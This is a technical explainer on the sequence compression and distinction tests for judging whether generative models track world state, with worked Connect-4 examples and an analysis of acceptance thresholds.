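# Sequence compression and sequence distinction: scoring whether a generative model keeps track of the state of its world

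## Why legal next moves do not show that a model knows the state

Sequence compression and sequence distinction test whether a generative sequence model, such as a large language model, keeps track of the situation a sequence describes. That situation might be where a taxi is after a list of turns, or what a board looks like after a list of moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced both tests because a model can score well on the usual check, whether its next step is legal, without keeping track of the situation at all.

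The motivating example is a city map. Developers ordinarily build a navigation tool by surveying the streets and running a search algorithm over them. They could instead collect turn-by-turn directions from many taxi rides, train a model to predict the next turn, and hope that it also learns the map. Good directions alone do not show that it has, because a model could give them for the kind of ride it trained on and still fail as soon as a ride departs from that pattern.

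### Tokens, states and the reject state

A *token* is one symbol from a finite list. In the taxi example, the tokens are the intersections, eight compass directions and an end marker, and a ride consists of its origin, its destination, the turns and the end marker. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) makes each square a token, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 takes two tokens. A *history* is the sequence of tokens so far, and a *continuation* is a sequence that follows it. A *generative model* is a rule that takes a history s and gives each token a probability of coming next. The tests need only these probabilities, not the model's internals.

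The world is a deterministic finite automaton (*automaton* for short): a finite set of states, one of them the start, with a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) uses a coffee machine as an example. Coffee costs 25 cents, the machine takes coins of 5, 10 and 20 cents, and its state is the sum so far. Whether the first ten cents came as one coin or two makes no difference to anything that happens afterwards, because an automaton's current state is its only record of the past.

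Vafa and colleagues give their automata a *reject* state. Every illegal token leads there, and nothing leads out. A sequence is legal if it never enters the reject state, so an unfinished ride is as legal as a finished one. On the map, a turn north at an intersection with no street to the north leads to the reject state. A ride's state consists of its current intersection and its destination, because the end marker is legal only on arrival. Their graph of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, which makes about 21 million such pairs.

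### What recovering the world means

Write W(q) for the set of legal continuations from state q, and M(s) for the set of continuations that the model generates with positive probability after history s. The model *recovers* the automaton if M(s) = W(q) for every legal state q and every history s that leads to q. (Real models give every token at least a sliver of probability, so in practice a minimum probability has to stand in for "positive". That choice has consequences of its own.)

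The equality requires the model to exclude every illegal continuation and allow every legal one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the first condition soundness and the second completeness. They also cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no learner is guaranteed to achieve both from sample sequences alone, even when the world is a finite automaton. Soundness alone is possible in principle. Full recovery is therefore better treated as a standard for comparison than as something to expect of a trained model.

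Vafa and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2.3 that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every legal history it gives positive probability to all the legal next tokens and to no others. Checking next tokens therefore avoids comparing whole sets of continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

A model that gets all continuations right also gets single tokens right, because a single token is a continuation of length one. For the converse, a continuation of k tokens is legal precisely when each token is legal at its position, since nothing leads out of the reject state. The model generates the continuation precisely when each token has positive probability at its position. By exactness, the two conditions agree on the first token. If that token is legal, adding it to the history gives another legal history,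 so exactness also applies to the second token, and so on up to the k-th. If the continuation contains an illegal token, the first such token has probability zero, so the continuation is neither legal nor generated by the model.

The induction works only if the model's predictions are exact after the original history and after every continuation of it, including histories that no test set will contain.

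### The next-token test

The proposition makes it natural to grade a model one token at a time. The *next-token test* gives a model many histories and reports how often its top prediction is legal. This is a sensible check. In one chess position that Toshniwal and colleagues discuss, the token f1 selects a bishop, and the legal next tokens are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. A model that predicts g1 may have missed that the piece is a bishop, and a model that predicts g2 may have missed the pawn on that square.

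Models do very well at predicting legal next moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on move lists from the board game Othello. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time when trained on synthetic games and 5.17% of the time when trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization of past games cannot explain this, because a version trained on a deliberately skewed set of games still erred only 0.02% of the time on games outside its training set.

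But the test requires much less than the proposition does, because it checks only one token and the proposition covers all of them, legal and illegal. Toshniwal and colleagues narrow this gap with a stricter variant called R-Precision. If a piece has five legal destinations, they take the model's five most probable squares and count how many are legal. Any such score is still an average, though, and the proposition allows no exceptions. A model can have few exceptions without having nearly recovered the world.

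### A model that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. The board has seven columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disk into any column that still has room, and they continue until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The tokens are the column numbers 1 to 7, and the state is the number of disks in each column. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 after every history makes no use of its input, yet with 1,000 rows its next move is legal in more than 99% of states.

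We can check the figure by counting boards. Each column holds between 0 and 1,000 disks, which makes 1,001⁷ boards, or about 1.007 × 10²¹. Exactly 10²¹ of them have room in all seven columns, so every move is legal on 99.3% of boards. A random move is still likely to be legal on most of the others, so the average chance that a random move is legal is about 99.9%.

The uniform model almost never generates a legal complete game. A complete game is a sequence of 7,000 moves with exactly 1,000 in each column. The model generates every sequence of 7,000 column numbers with equal probability, and only about one in 94 billion of those is a legal game. Its 99.9% score for next moves measures how seldom the state restricts the next move, not how much of the state the model retains. The score also depends on giving each board equal weight. If the players fill column 1 to the top, then column 2, and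 so on, the uniform model's choices over that game are legal only four times in seven.

Trained chess models show a similar gap, so the problem isn't limited to the uniform model, which nobody would train. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, and those with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. They then had an adversary play White against each model from 1,000 openings. The adversary always chose the legal move after which the model gave the most probability to some illegal reply. A model trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-token training made an illegal move in 97.2% of these contests. Its counterpart trained on sixteen million human games did better from the same openings. But when Balogh and Jelasity replaced the openings with random legal moves, the adversary succeeded 66.7% of the time after twenty such moves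 and 86.4% after sixty.

None of the 24 models was sound. It is harder to tell how much of the board each had lost track of, because an adversary searches for rare failures and needs only one to win. Some models also broke down abruptly once a game ran longer than any in training, so not every illegal move is evidence that the model had lost track of the position. The experiment shows that a model can make legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games and still have gaps that an opponent can reach by legal play, often nearly every time it tries.

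### What the Myhill–Nerode theorem contributes

A theorem about automata explains why single steps are a poor guide. Call two histories equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that some finite automaton describes a set of legal sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. They also proved that the smallest such automaton, called the *minimal* automaton, has one state per class. For any two different states in it, some continuation is therefore legal from one and illegal from the other.

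*Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) defines the *future* of a state as the set of continuations that the automaton accepts from it. An automaton is minimal when no two of its states have the same future. Suppose the states in cumulative Connect-4 recorded the colour of every disk as well as the number of disks in each column. Two boards with equal column counts but different colours would then be different states, even though the same continuations are legal from both, because colour doesn't affect which moves are legal in this game. It would be unfair to mark a model down for treating these boards alike, and using only the column counts as the state avoids this by making the automaton minimal.

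The theorem defines "same state" purely in terms of continuations, so a tester can use it to examine a model that only predicts the next token, provided that the true rules are known and a finite automaton can express them. A tester can also ask a model for the state directly, but the model must be trained to output it, as in the benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026), where models learn to output the complete board after every move.

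The shortest continuation that separates two states can be long. With 1,000 rows, it takes 1,000 drops into column 1 to separate an empty board from one with a single disk in that column. The last drop is legal only on the board that started empty. For an automaton with N states, Straubing and Weil prove that N − 2 tokens are always enough. Most automata need far fewer. Berstel and colleagues report that only a few need more than about the logarithm of N, which is around 70 tokens for 10²¹ states. Cumulative Connect-4 is one of the exceptions because its rules depend on counts that take many moves to reach their limit.

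The theorem is consistent with Proposition 2.3, under which single steps suffice, because confusing two states does eventually cause a wrong single step. A model that confuses the empty board with the one-disk board makes no mistake on the next move or the one after. It makes its mistake after a much longer history, when column 1 is full on one board and not on the other. Checking every legal history would catch this error, but checking typical histories would mostly miss it.

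### Fragmentation and conflation

Since a state is a class of histories, a model can get the states wrong by splitting a class or by merging several. In *fragmentation*, the model treats one true state as several. For example, two routes lead to the same corner with the same destination ahead, but the model allows a left turn after only one of them. In *conflation*, the model treats several true states as one. For example, two corners may both have streets going only north and east, and a model that treats them as the same corner will be right about the next turn at each but wrong a few blocks later.

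The uniform Connect-4 model conflates all 10²¹ boards and fragments none of them, because it treats any two histories alike. For fragmentation with a perfect record on the next-token test, take a model that always repeats the previous column while it has room and otherwise moves to the lowest-numbered open one. It never makes an illegal move. But a drop in column 1 and then one in column 2 gives the same board as the two drops in reverse order, and the model will continue only with column 2 in the one case and only with column 1 in the other. By the definition of recovery it has split one board in two, even though it must keep some count of the disks to play legally at all. (Whether such a habit deserves to count as ignorance of the state is a fair question, and one that matters for reading low scores.)

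A model can make both errors at once. If its predictions depend only on the last ten turns of a ride, it cannot distinguish two corners reached by the same ten turns, and it may predict different next turns at a single corner after two different approaches. The amount of one error does not determine the amount of the other, so Vafa and colleagues use two tests, compression for fragmentation and distinction for conflation. Both tests compare a pair of histories, whereas the next-token test checks each history on its own.

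## The boundary between two states, and the scores built on it

Both tests compare the continuations that may follow two histories, but comparing complete lists would be impractical. Most of each list would also be uninformative, because two different states usually share many legal continuations. Vafa and colleagues therefore focus on where the lists first differ, which they call the Myhill–Nerode boundary. They compute all three of their scores from these boundaries.

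The definitions are easiest to follow in a small game, so this section uses cumulative Connect-4 with two columns of three slots. Neither this version nor the scores worked out on it below come from the paper. The tokens are 1 and 2, and a game lasts six moves. Each of the 16 boards is written as its column counts, so (2, 0) has two disks in column 1 and none in column 2. A model may also stop, which is right only on a full board, but the continuations below list only the columns.

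Histories 12 and 21 both lead to (1, 1), and history 11 leads to (2, 0). Both columns are open on both boards, so a model that confuses the two boards can still get the next move right every time.

### Interior and boundary

On board (1, 1), each column has room for two more disks, so a continuation is legal if it contains at most two 1s and at most two 2s. There are 18 such continuations. On board (2, 0), a legal continuation contains at most one 1 and at most three 2s, and there are 13 of these.

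The *interior* of two states q₁ and q₂ is the set of continuations that are legal from both:

I(q₁, q₂) = W(q₁) ∩ W(q₂)

In the example, it consists of the eight sequences with at most one 1 and at most two 2s: 1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212 and 221. None of these can distinguish the two boards.

The *boundary* of q₁ against q₂ is the set of minimal continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. With ∖ for "but not in", the definition is:

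B(q₁, q₂) = { a₁…aₖ in W(q₁) ∖ W(q₂), where a₁…aⱼ is in I(q₁, q₂) for every j < k }

Every token in a boundary continuation is legal from both states except the last, which is legal from q₁ but not from q₂. When q₁ is (1, 1) and q₂ is (2, 0), the last token has to be a second 1, because column 1 has room for only one more disk in q₂. The boundary consists of 11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121 and 2211.

Ten of the 18 continuations that are legal from (1, 1) are illegal from (2, 0), but four of these only extend a boundary continuation. For example, 112 is illegal from (2, 0) because 11 already is. Leaving out these four avoids counting a single difference between the boards several times.

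The boundary depends on the order of the two states. For (2, 0) against (1, 1), it is 222, 1222, 2122 and 2212, each of which ends with a third 2. The boundary for (1, 1) against (2, 0) can't share any of these continuations, because it contains only continuations that are legal from (1, 1), and none of these four are.

On larger boards, the interior quickly becomes too large to search. Vafa and colleagues take two boards that allow the same next moves in a larger game. The continuations in their boundary range from 4 to 30 moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves lie in the interior, so they don't distinguish the boards.

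### The boundary that a model draws

A model has a boundary too, with the continuations that it accepts, the set M(s), in place of the legal ones. For two histories s₁ and s₂:

B_M(s₁, s₂) = { x₁…xₖ in M(s₁) ∖ M(s₂), where x₁…xⱼ is in M(s₁) ∩ M(s₂) for every j < k }

This definition refers to histories because a tester cannot see which state, if any, the model has assigned to a history.

The boundary between two histories or states is empty exactly when every continuation that may follow the first may also follow the second. If some continuation may follow only the first, cutting it off right after the first token that the second excludes gives a member of the boundary. So if a model's boundary is empty in both directions, the model accepts the same continuations after both histories.

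Two fractions compare the model's boundary with the true one. *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model also draws:

recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) ∖ M(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

*Boundary precision* is the share of the model's boundary that is true:

precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (W(q₁) ∖ W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

Neither denominator includes the interior, so the continuations two states share don't raise either score, however many there are. This is the main improvement on the next-token test.

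The numerator of the recall counts a true boundary continuation if the model accepts it after s₁ and rejects it after s₂, even if the model rejects it for the wrong reason. Suppose a model is exact after history 21, but after history 11 it plays only column 2 until that column is full. After 11 it accepts only 2, 22, 222 and 2221. It therefore rejects all six continuations in the boundary of (1, 1) against (2, 0), and its recall for 21 against 11 is 6/6.

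But this model separates the two histories much too early. Its own boundary for 21 against 11 is 1, 21 and 221, which are all legal on both boards, so its precision is 0/3. Reporting only recall in this direction would give a perfect score to a model whose boundary contains no sequence that distinguishes the boards. In the other direction, precision is 1/1 but recall is 1/4, because the model does not accept 1222, 2122 or 2212 after history 11.

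### Compression gives each pair all or nothing

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so q₁ = q₂. No continuation can be both legal and illegal from the same state, so the true boundary is empty. Recall would require dividing by zero, and Vafa and colleagues report only precision. The numerator of precision is also zero, whatever the model does. If the model's boundary contains even one continuation, the denominator is positive and precision is 0. If it contains none, precision is 0/0, which they set to 1 because the boundary is "correctly empty".

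Each pair therefore scores either 0 or 1. A compression score of 0.5 means that the test found no difference for half of the pairs, or somewhat more or less than half if some states contribute more pairs than others. It does not mean that the model is consistent on half of the continuations.

A model can be exact except that it rejects the continuation 11 after the history 21. After 211, it gives column 1 no probability, although that column has room for one more disk. The model's boundary for 12 against 21 is then the single continuation 11, so the pair's compression score is 0.

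This model never makes an illegal move. In Balogh and Jelasity's terms it is sound but not complete, so it fails compression because of a kind of fault that training on samples cannot be relied on to remove. This one gap has a limited effect over the whole game, however. Nine of the 16 boards can each be reached by more than one history. If these nine boards count equally and each pair of histories is scored in both orders, the model's compression score is about 0.91.

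The order matters because the test runs in one direction. For 21 against 12, the near-exact model accepts after 12 everything it accepts after 21, so the boundary is empty and the model scores 1. In the map experiments, Vafa and colleagues generate continuations after one history and check them after the other, and *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes the same one-way check. A tester who picks the order at random will miss a gap like this one half the time, however many continuations they try.

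The version for large language models does not have this limitation. It uses seating puzzles, in which a state is the set of seating arrangements still possible. The tester picks the next statement and asks the model whether that statement is allowed after each of the two histories. A pair fails if the answers differ, whichever history got the yes.

Failing a pair over one continuation may seem harsh. At least one later paper, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), uses the same Manhattan benchmark but defines compression precision as the fraction of continuations generated after one route that the model also accepts after the other. If every continuation counts equally, the near-exact model then scores 15/18 for 12 against 21, because only 11, 112 and 1122 fail. That is arguably a fairer description of a model with one gap. The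 fraction can never be lower than the all-or-nothing score on the same continuations, so scores from the two definitions are not comparable, even though they have the same name.

The fraction has a serious weakness, however, because it counts the interior again. Suppose the columns have ten slots instead of three, and a model treats history 12 correctly but treats history 21 as if it had led to (2, 0). This is a plain case of fragmentation, since the model has put two histories of one board on two different boards. All 512 sequences of nine moves are legal from (1, 1), and only one of them, nine 1s in a row, is illegal from (2, 0). On continuations of that length, the model's judgments for the two histories would agree 99.8% of the time. The all-or-nothing rule gives the pair 0, provided that the tester finds the one continuation on which they differ.

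### Distinction gives partial credit

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and reports recall and precision, averaged over pairs of states. Both can take fractional values between 0 and 1. For 21 against 11, the near-exact model misses one of the six continuations in the true boundary, so its recall is 5/6. All five continuations in its own boundary are also in the true one, so its precision is 5/5.

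The uniform model accepts every sequence after every history, so its boundary between any two states is empty. Its recall is therefore 0 for any two different states whose true boundary is not empty. For 21 against 11, recall is 0/6. Its compression score is 1 for every pair, because it never splits one state into several.

A model that faithfully follows the wrong automaton still gets a perfect compression score if histories that lead to the same true state always lead to the same state in the model's automaton. The uniform model is an extreme case, since its automaton has only one state and so meets this condition trivially. An automaton that records only the last move does not meet it, because 12 and 21 lead to the same true state but to different states in that automaton.

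A model could count the disks in both columns perfectly but play as if each column had four slots. Its record of the board would be exact, and it would have only one rule wrong. For 21 against 11, its boundary consists of the 20 continuations that end on a third 1 and contain at most three 2s. All of these are illegal from (1, 1), where column 1 has room for only two disks, so its precision is 0/20. Its recall is 0/6, because it accepts all six true boundary continuations after both histories. On these two boards it gets the same compression and recall as the uniform model, which keeps no record of the disks. The distinction scores depend on whether the model predicts the right consequences of being in one state and not another, rather than on how much information about the state it has stored.

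Comparing two states in only one order can also miss a wrong rule. A model might count the disks in column 1 and the moves so far, and stop after six moves, but never check whether column 2 is full. For 21 against 11, its boundary matches the true one, so its recall and precision are both 1. For 11 against 21, the true boundary depends on column 2 filling up, so the model's boundary is empty and its recall is 0. The original test picks its pairs of states at random, so either order is equally likely and the model's average recall for these two boards would be 1/2. A tester who always put the same board first would report 1 or 0, depending on the board.

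The table collects these results. Each fraction shows the count on which the score rests, and 0/0 marks an empty boundary.

| Model | Compression, 12 against 21 | Compression, 21 against 12 | Recall, 21 against 11 | Precision, 21 against 11 | Recall, 11 against 21 | Precision, 11 against 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0/6 | 0/0 | 0/4 | 0/0 |
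| Near-exact (refuses 11 after 21) | 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Counts correctly, assumes four slots | 1 | 1 | 0/6 | 0/20 | 0/4 | 0/15 |
| Never checks whether column 2 is full | 1 | 1 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 0/4 | 0/0 |
| Plays only column 2 after 11 | 1 | 1 | 6/6 | 0/3 | 1/4 | 1/1 |

Compression is not enough on its own, because it would rank the uniform model level with the exact one and above the near-exact one. That ranking correctly reflects fragmentation, which is all that compression measures, but it is clearly wrong as a ranking of how accurately the models represent the game.

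Distinction is not enough either, though the three-slot game is too small to show this well. With ten slots per column, the boundary of (1, 1) against (2, 0) contains 48,620 continuations. Suppose a model is exact except that it rejects one of these after history 21 and a different one after history 12. Compared with history 11, both histories have a recall above 0.9999 and a precision of 1. But the compression score for board (1, 1) is 0 in both orders, because the model accepts different continuations after 12 and 21. Distinction compares histories of different states, so a small disagreement between two histories of the same state barely affects it.

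### When a boundary is empty

Vafa and colleagues write that for two different states "there must be a true boundary". The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees slightly less. For different states q₁ and q₂, some continuation must be legal from one and not the other, but the state it is legal from could be either. If every continuation that is legal from q₁ is also legal from q₂, the boundary of q₁ against q₂ is empty even though the states are different.

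This happens whenever one board has all the disks of another and some more. For example, (2, 1) has room for one more disk in column 1 and two in column 2, and (1, 1) has at least as much room in both. Every continuation that is legal on (2, 1) is therefore also legal on (1, 1), so the boundary of (2, 1) against (1, 1) is empty. The boundary of (1, 1) against (2, 1) consists of the same six continuations as before, from 11 to 2211.

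In this game, the 16 boards make 240 ordered pairs of different boards, and 84 of them (35%) have an empty true boundary. Recall for these pairs is 0/0, and the value a tester assigns to it greatly affects the average. If each such pair counts as 0, even the exact model has an average recall of only 0.65. If each counts as 1, the uniform model averages 0.35, although its recall is 0 on every other pair. Leaving these pairs out is the sensible choice, since the exact model then averages 1 and the uniform model 0.

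A tester can also avoid the problem by comparing only boards with the same number of disks. If two such boards differ, each has more room than the other in some column, so neither boundary is empty. In their Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues compare positions from games of the same length, but Othello's rules are more complicated, and equal length may not rule out every empty boundary. On the Manhattan map, a boundary is empty only if every ride that can be completed from one state can also be completed from the other by the same turns. This is presumably rare on an irregular street map, but less rare if the tester looks only at the first few turns, because many corners look alike for a few blocks.

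Precision is 0/0 when a model's boundary is empty but the true one is not, as happens with the uniform model for every pair in the table. The paper's phrase "correctly empty" suggests that an incorrectly empty boundary should not get a 1, but the paper gives no value for this case and mentions only recall for its own uniform model. How the tester handles such pairs also affects less extreme models. The model that never checks column 2 has a precision of 6/6 in one direction and 0/0 in the other, so its average is 1 if the tester drops the second pair and 1/2 if the tester scores it as 0. Dropping such pairs favours models that seldom draw a boundary but are right when they do, so precision calculated this way is hard to interpret without recall.

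The published scores for untrained models do not resolve the question. For a transformer with random weights, Vafa and colleagues report 0.00 on all three scores for the Manhattan map. In Othello, the untrained transformer gets 0.00 for compression, 0.02 for distinction precision and 0.14 for distinction recall. Its compression score is therefore zero in both settings, whereas the uniform model, which it might be expected to resemble, has perfect compression.

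The Othello figures at least have a plausible explanation. Players fill 60 squares over a full game, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each about 0.017, only slightly above the original experiments' 0.01 threshold for accepting a token. Small random differences between histories could then push some moves below the threshold after one history but not after another. Such a model would produce boundaries everywhere, nearly all of them false, and occasionally match a true one by chance, which is roughly the reported pattern.

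The compression score of 0.00 on the map is more puzzling. With 4,580 intersections, eight directions and an end marker, a uniform distribution gives each token a probability of about 0.0002, far below the threshold. A model close to uniform would therefore accept nothing after any history. Its boundary would be empty for every pair, and its compression score would be 1 under the stated convention. Perhaps the random weights favoured a few tokens enough to put them over the threshold, or perhaps the scoring software treats a model that accepts nothing as having failed. The paper does not discuss the case. Anyone who recomputes the scores should check how the released software handles it, because a model that accepts no continuation could get either the best possible compression score or the worst, depending on the convention used.

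## Deciding which continuations a model accepts

The models in the small game either allowed a move or didn't. Most trained networks give every token some probability, even a turn where there is no street. They end in a *softmax*, which exponentiates a raw score for each token and divides by the sum, and an exponential is never zero. If every continuation with positive probability counted as accepted, these networks would get the same scores as the uniform model, however much they had learned.

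### A minimum probability for every token

Vafa and colleagues therefore require each token's probability to exceed an acceptance threshold ε, which is 0.01 in their main results. With m(a | s) for the probability of token a after history s, the accepted continuations are:

M(s) = { a₁…aₖ, where m(aⱼ | s a₁…aⱼ₋₁) > ε for every j ≤ k }

In other words, the model accepts a continuation if it accepts the least probable token in it. (The seating puzzles need no ε, because there the tester simply asks the language model whether a statement is allowed.)

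A threshold on the probability of the whole continuation would penalize length. Suppose a perfect model of a street grid gives each of two legal turns a probability of 1/2. Seven turns then have a probability of 1/128, so with a threshold of 0.01 the model would reject every continuation longer than six turns. To accept a continuation of 90 legal turns, the threshold would have to be below 8 × 10⁻²⁸. A 20-turn continuation containing an illegal turn with a probability of one in a million would then be accepted too, because its total probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹², far above that threshold.

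Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) used a per-token threshold for this reason in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, a study of nested brackets. They say a model generates a language if, for some threshold ε, it accepts exactly the sequences in that language. They point out that one model generates several languages as ε varies, and that a softmax model generates every possible string once ε is small enough.

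Even among sequences of the same length, total probability is a poor guide to legality. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and this outweighs the error. Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, they confirm that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

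Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities would remove the penalty for length, but high-probability tokens could then offset an illegal one. For example, nine turns with probability 0.99 and one illegal turn with probability 0.0001 have a geometric mean of 0.39.

### Where the threshold comes from

The rule comes from text generation. The training loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that then occurs, so models learn to spread a little probability over every word. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the result as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. Truncation sampling, which discards improbable words before drawing the next one, is then an attempt to recover the words that were possible under the true distribution. The paper's ε-sampling keeps every word with a probability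 above ε.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves a sufficient condition for such a threshold to be safe. Suppose the model gives every token at least a fraction r of its true probability. The tokens that can occur have a total true probability of 1, so the model gives them at least r in total. That leaves at most 1 − r for any token that can't occur, so a threshold of 1 − r excludes all such tokens.

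For ε = 0.01, the condition requires the model to give every possible token at least 99% of its true probability. A model that gives 0.43 to a turn whose true probability is 0.5 gives it 86% of that probability, and would need a threshold of 0.14. Few models will meet the condition at 0.01, but the threshold may still work for those that don't, because the proof assumes that all the misplaced probability lands on a single token. The condition guarantees that the threshold discards impossible tokens, but the threshold will also discard legal tokens that are rare.

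A suitable ε depends on the vocabulary. For GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, Hewitt, Manning and Liang tried values from 0.0001 to 0.001. On the Manhattan map, a ride can continue only with one of eight directions or the end marker, so a larger value is reasonable. But at most 99 tokens can have a probability above 0.01 at once, so at ε = 0.01 even a perfect model would reject at least one legal token in any state with a hundred or more.

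Their remedy, η-sampling, lowers the threshold when the model is uncertain. The threshold is the smaller of ε and √ε · e⁻ʰ, where h is the entropy of the model's distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With 100 equally probable tokens and ε = 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.001. Each token has a probability of 0.01, so the model accepts all of them.

### Top-k and top-p acceptance

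Two other sampling rules can decide acceptance. *Top-k* accepts the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* accepts the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.

Top-k is a poor fit for any world whose states differ in their number of legal moves. The intersections on the Manhattan map have a median of two legal directions. At an intersection with two, even a model that has learned the map perfectly must reject a legal turn if k = 1 and accept at least two illegal turns if k = 4.

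In the game with two columns of three slots, no fixed k gives a good score to an exact model that divides its probability equally between the open columns. The boundary of (1, 1) against (2, 0) has six continuations. With k = 1 and ties going to column 1, the model accepts 1, 11, 112 and 1122 after history 21, and 1, 12, 122 and 1222 after history 11. Only one of the six, 11, is accepted after the first history and not the second, so recall is 1/6. With k = 2, the model accepts both columns whether or not they are full (as long as it ranks a full column above stopping), so recall is 0/6.

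Setting k to the true number of legal moves, as the R-Precision score for chess does, would solve the problem. But it would give the model part of the answer, because the tester would use the true state to decide how many tokens to accept.

Top-p adapts better, but it can discard legal tokens when one token has most of the probability. GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p with p = 0.95 allows no other continuation. On the map, if a model gives 0.96 to one legal turn and 0.04 to another, top-p would accept only the first, whereas a threshold of ε = 0.01 would accept both.

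All three rules accept tokens from the top of the model's ranking down to some cutoff. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, find the same structure in almost every truncation rule in use. Given any two such rules, at any one step, one accepts every token that the other accepts, so changing the rule only moves the cutoff. If a model ranks an illegal turn above a legal one, no rule of this kind can accept the legal turn and reject the illegal one, as Finlayson and colleagues also note. Ranking errors therefore come from the model, but errors that another cutoff would remove are harder to attribute.

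### How the scores change with the rule

Vafa and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests under ten settings. They used three transformers, one trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with random delays added to the streets, and one on random walks. Each cell below gives the compression score, distinction precision and distinction recall, in that order.

| Acceptance rule | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
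|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.08 / 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.38 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.38 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 0.36 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.79 / 1.00 / 0.97 |
| ε = 0.000001 | 0.70 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.11 |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 0.14 / 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.69 / 0.30 |
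| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.21 / 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.98 / 0.51 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.05 / 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.96 / 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.39 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Top-p, p = 0.999 | 0.31 / 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.73 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

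These figures come from smaller samples than the main results. Judging by the standard errors, the compression scores for ε were computed from roughly 70 to 100 states, and those for the random-walk model under top-k and top-p from about 40. The main distinction test used 1,000 pairs of states. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable, but the random-walk model's rise in compression from 0.46 to 0.79 is about four times the standard error of the difference.

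Lowering ε raises compression because the model comes to accept nearly every continuation. This removes false differences between two histories of the same state, but also true differences between two states. At ε = 0.000001, the random-walk model has almost no fragmentation, but its recall is only 0.11. These scores are close to the uniform model's compression of 1 and recall of 0.

A made-up corner shows the same thing on a small scale. Two routes lead there, with the same destination ahead, and the only streets go north and east. The model gives these probabilities:

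| Turn | Legal | After route A | After route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | yes | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| East | yes | 0.43 | 0.012 |
| West | no | 0.015 | 0.004 |

A tester generates turns after route A and checks them after route B. At ε = 0.1, the pair fails because the model accepts east only after A. At ε = 0.01, the model accepts east after both routes but west only after A, so the pair still fails. Below 0.004, the model accepts all three turns after both routes and the pair passes, although west is illegal. The model ranks the legal turns first after both routes, yet no ε gives the correct set for both. Top-k with k = 2 would accept the correct turns at this corner, but not at a corner with one or three legal turns.

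The fall in recall also indicates how much probability the random-walk model gives to illegal turns. A recall of 0.97 at ε = 0.0001 means that the last turn of a true boundary continuation, the only turn that is illegal after the second history, nearly always has a probability of 0.0001 or less after that history. The model accepts most of these turns at ε = 0.000001, so more than four-fifths of them must have probabilities between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The recall of 1.00 at ε = 0.1 means that the legal turns in the same continuations nearly always have probabilities above 0.1. For measuring distinction, there is therefore a wide gap between illegal and legal turns in which to set the threshold, and 0.0001 is near the bottom of it.

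The trade-off is less clear for the two shortest-path models. Recall for the noisy version rises from 0.20 to 0.34 as ε falls to 0.0001, then seems to drop. These models presumably give little probability to legal turns that leave the shortest path. A high ε therefore makes them reject many true boundary continuations after both histories, while a very low ε makes them accept many after both.

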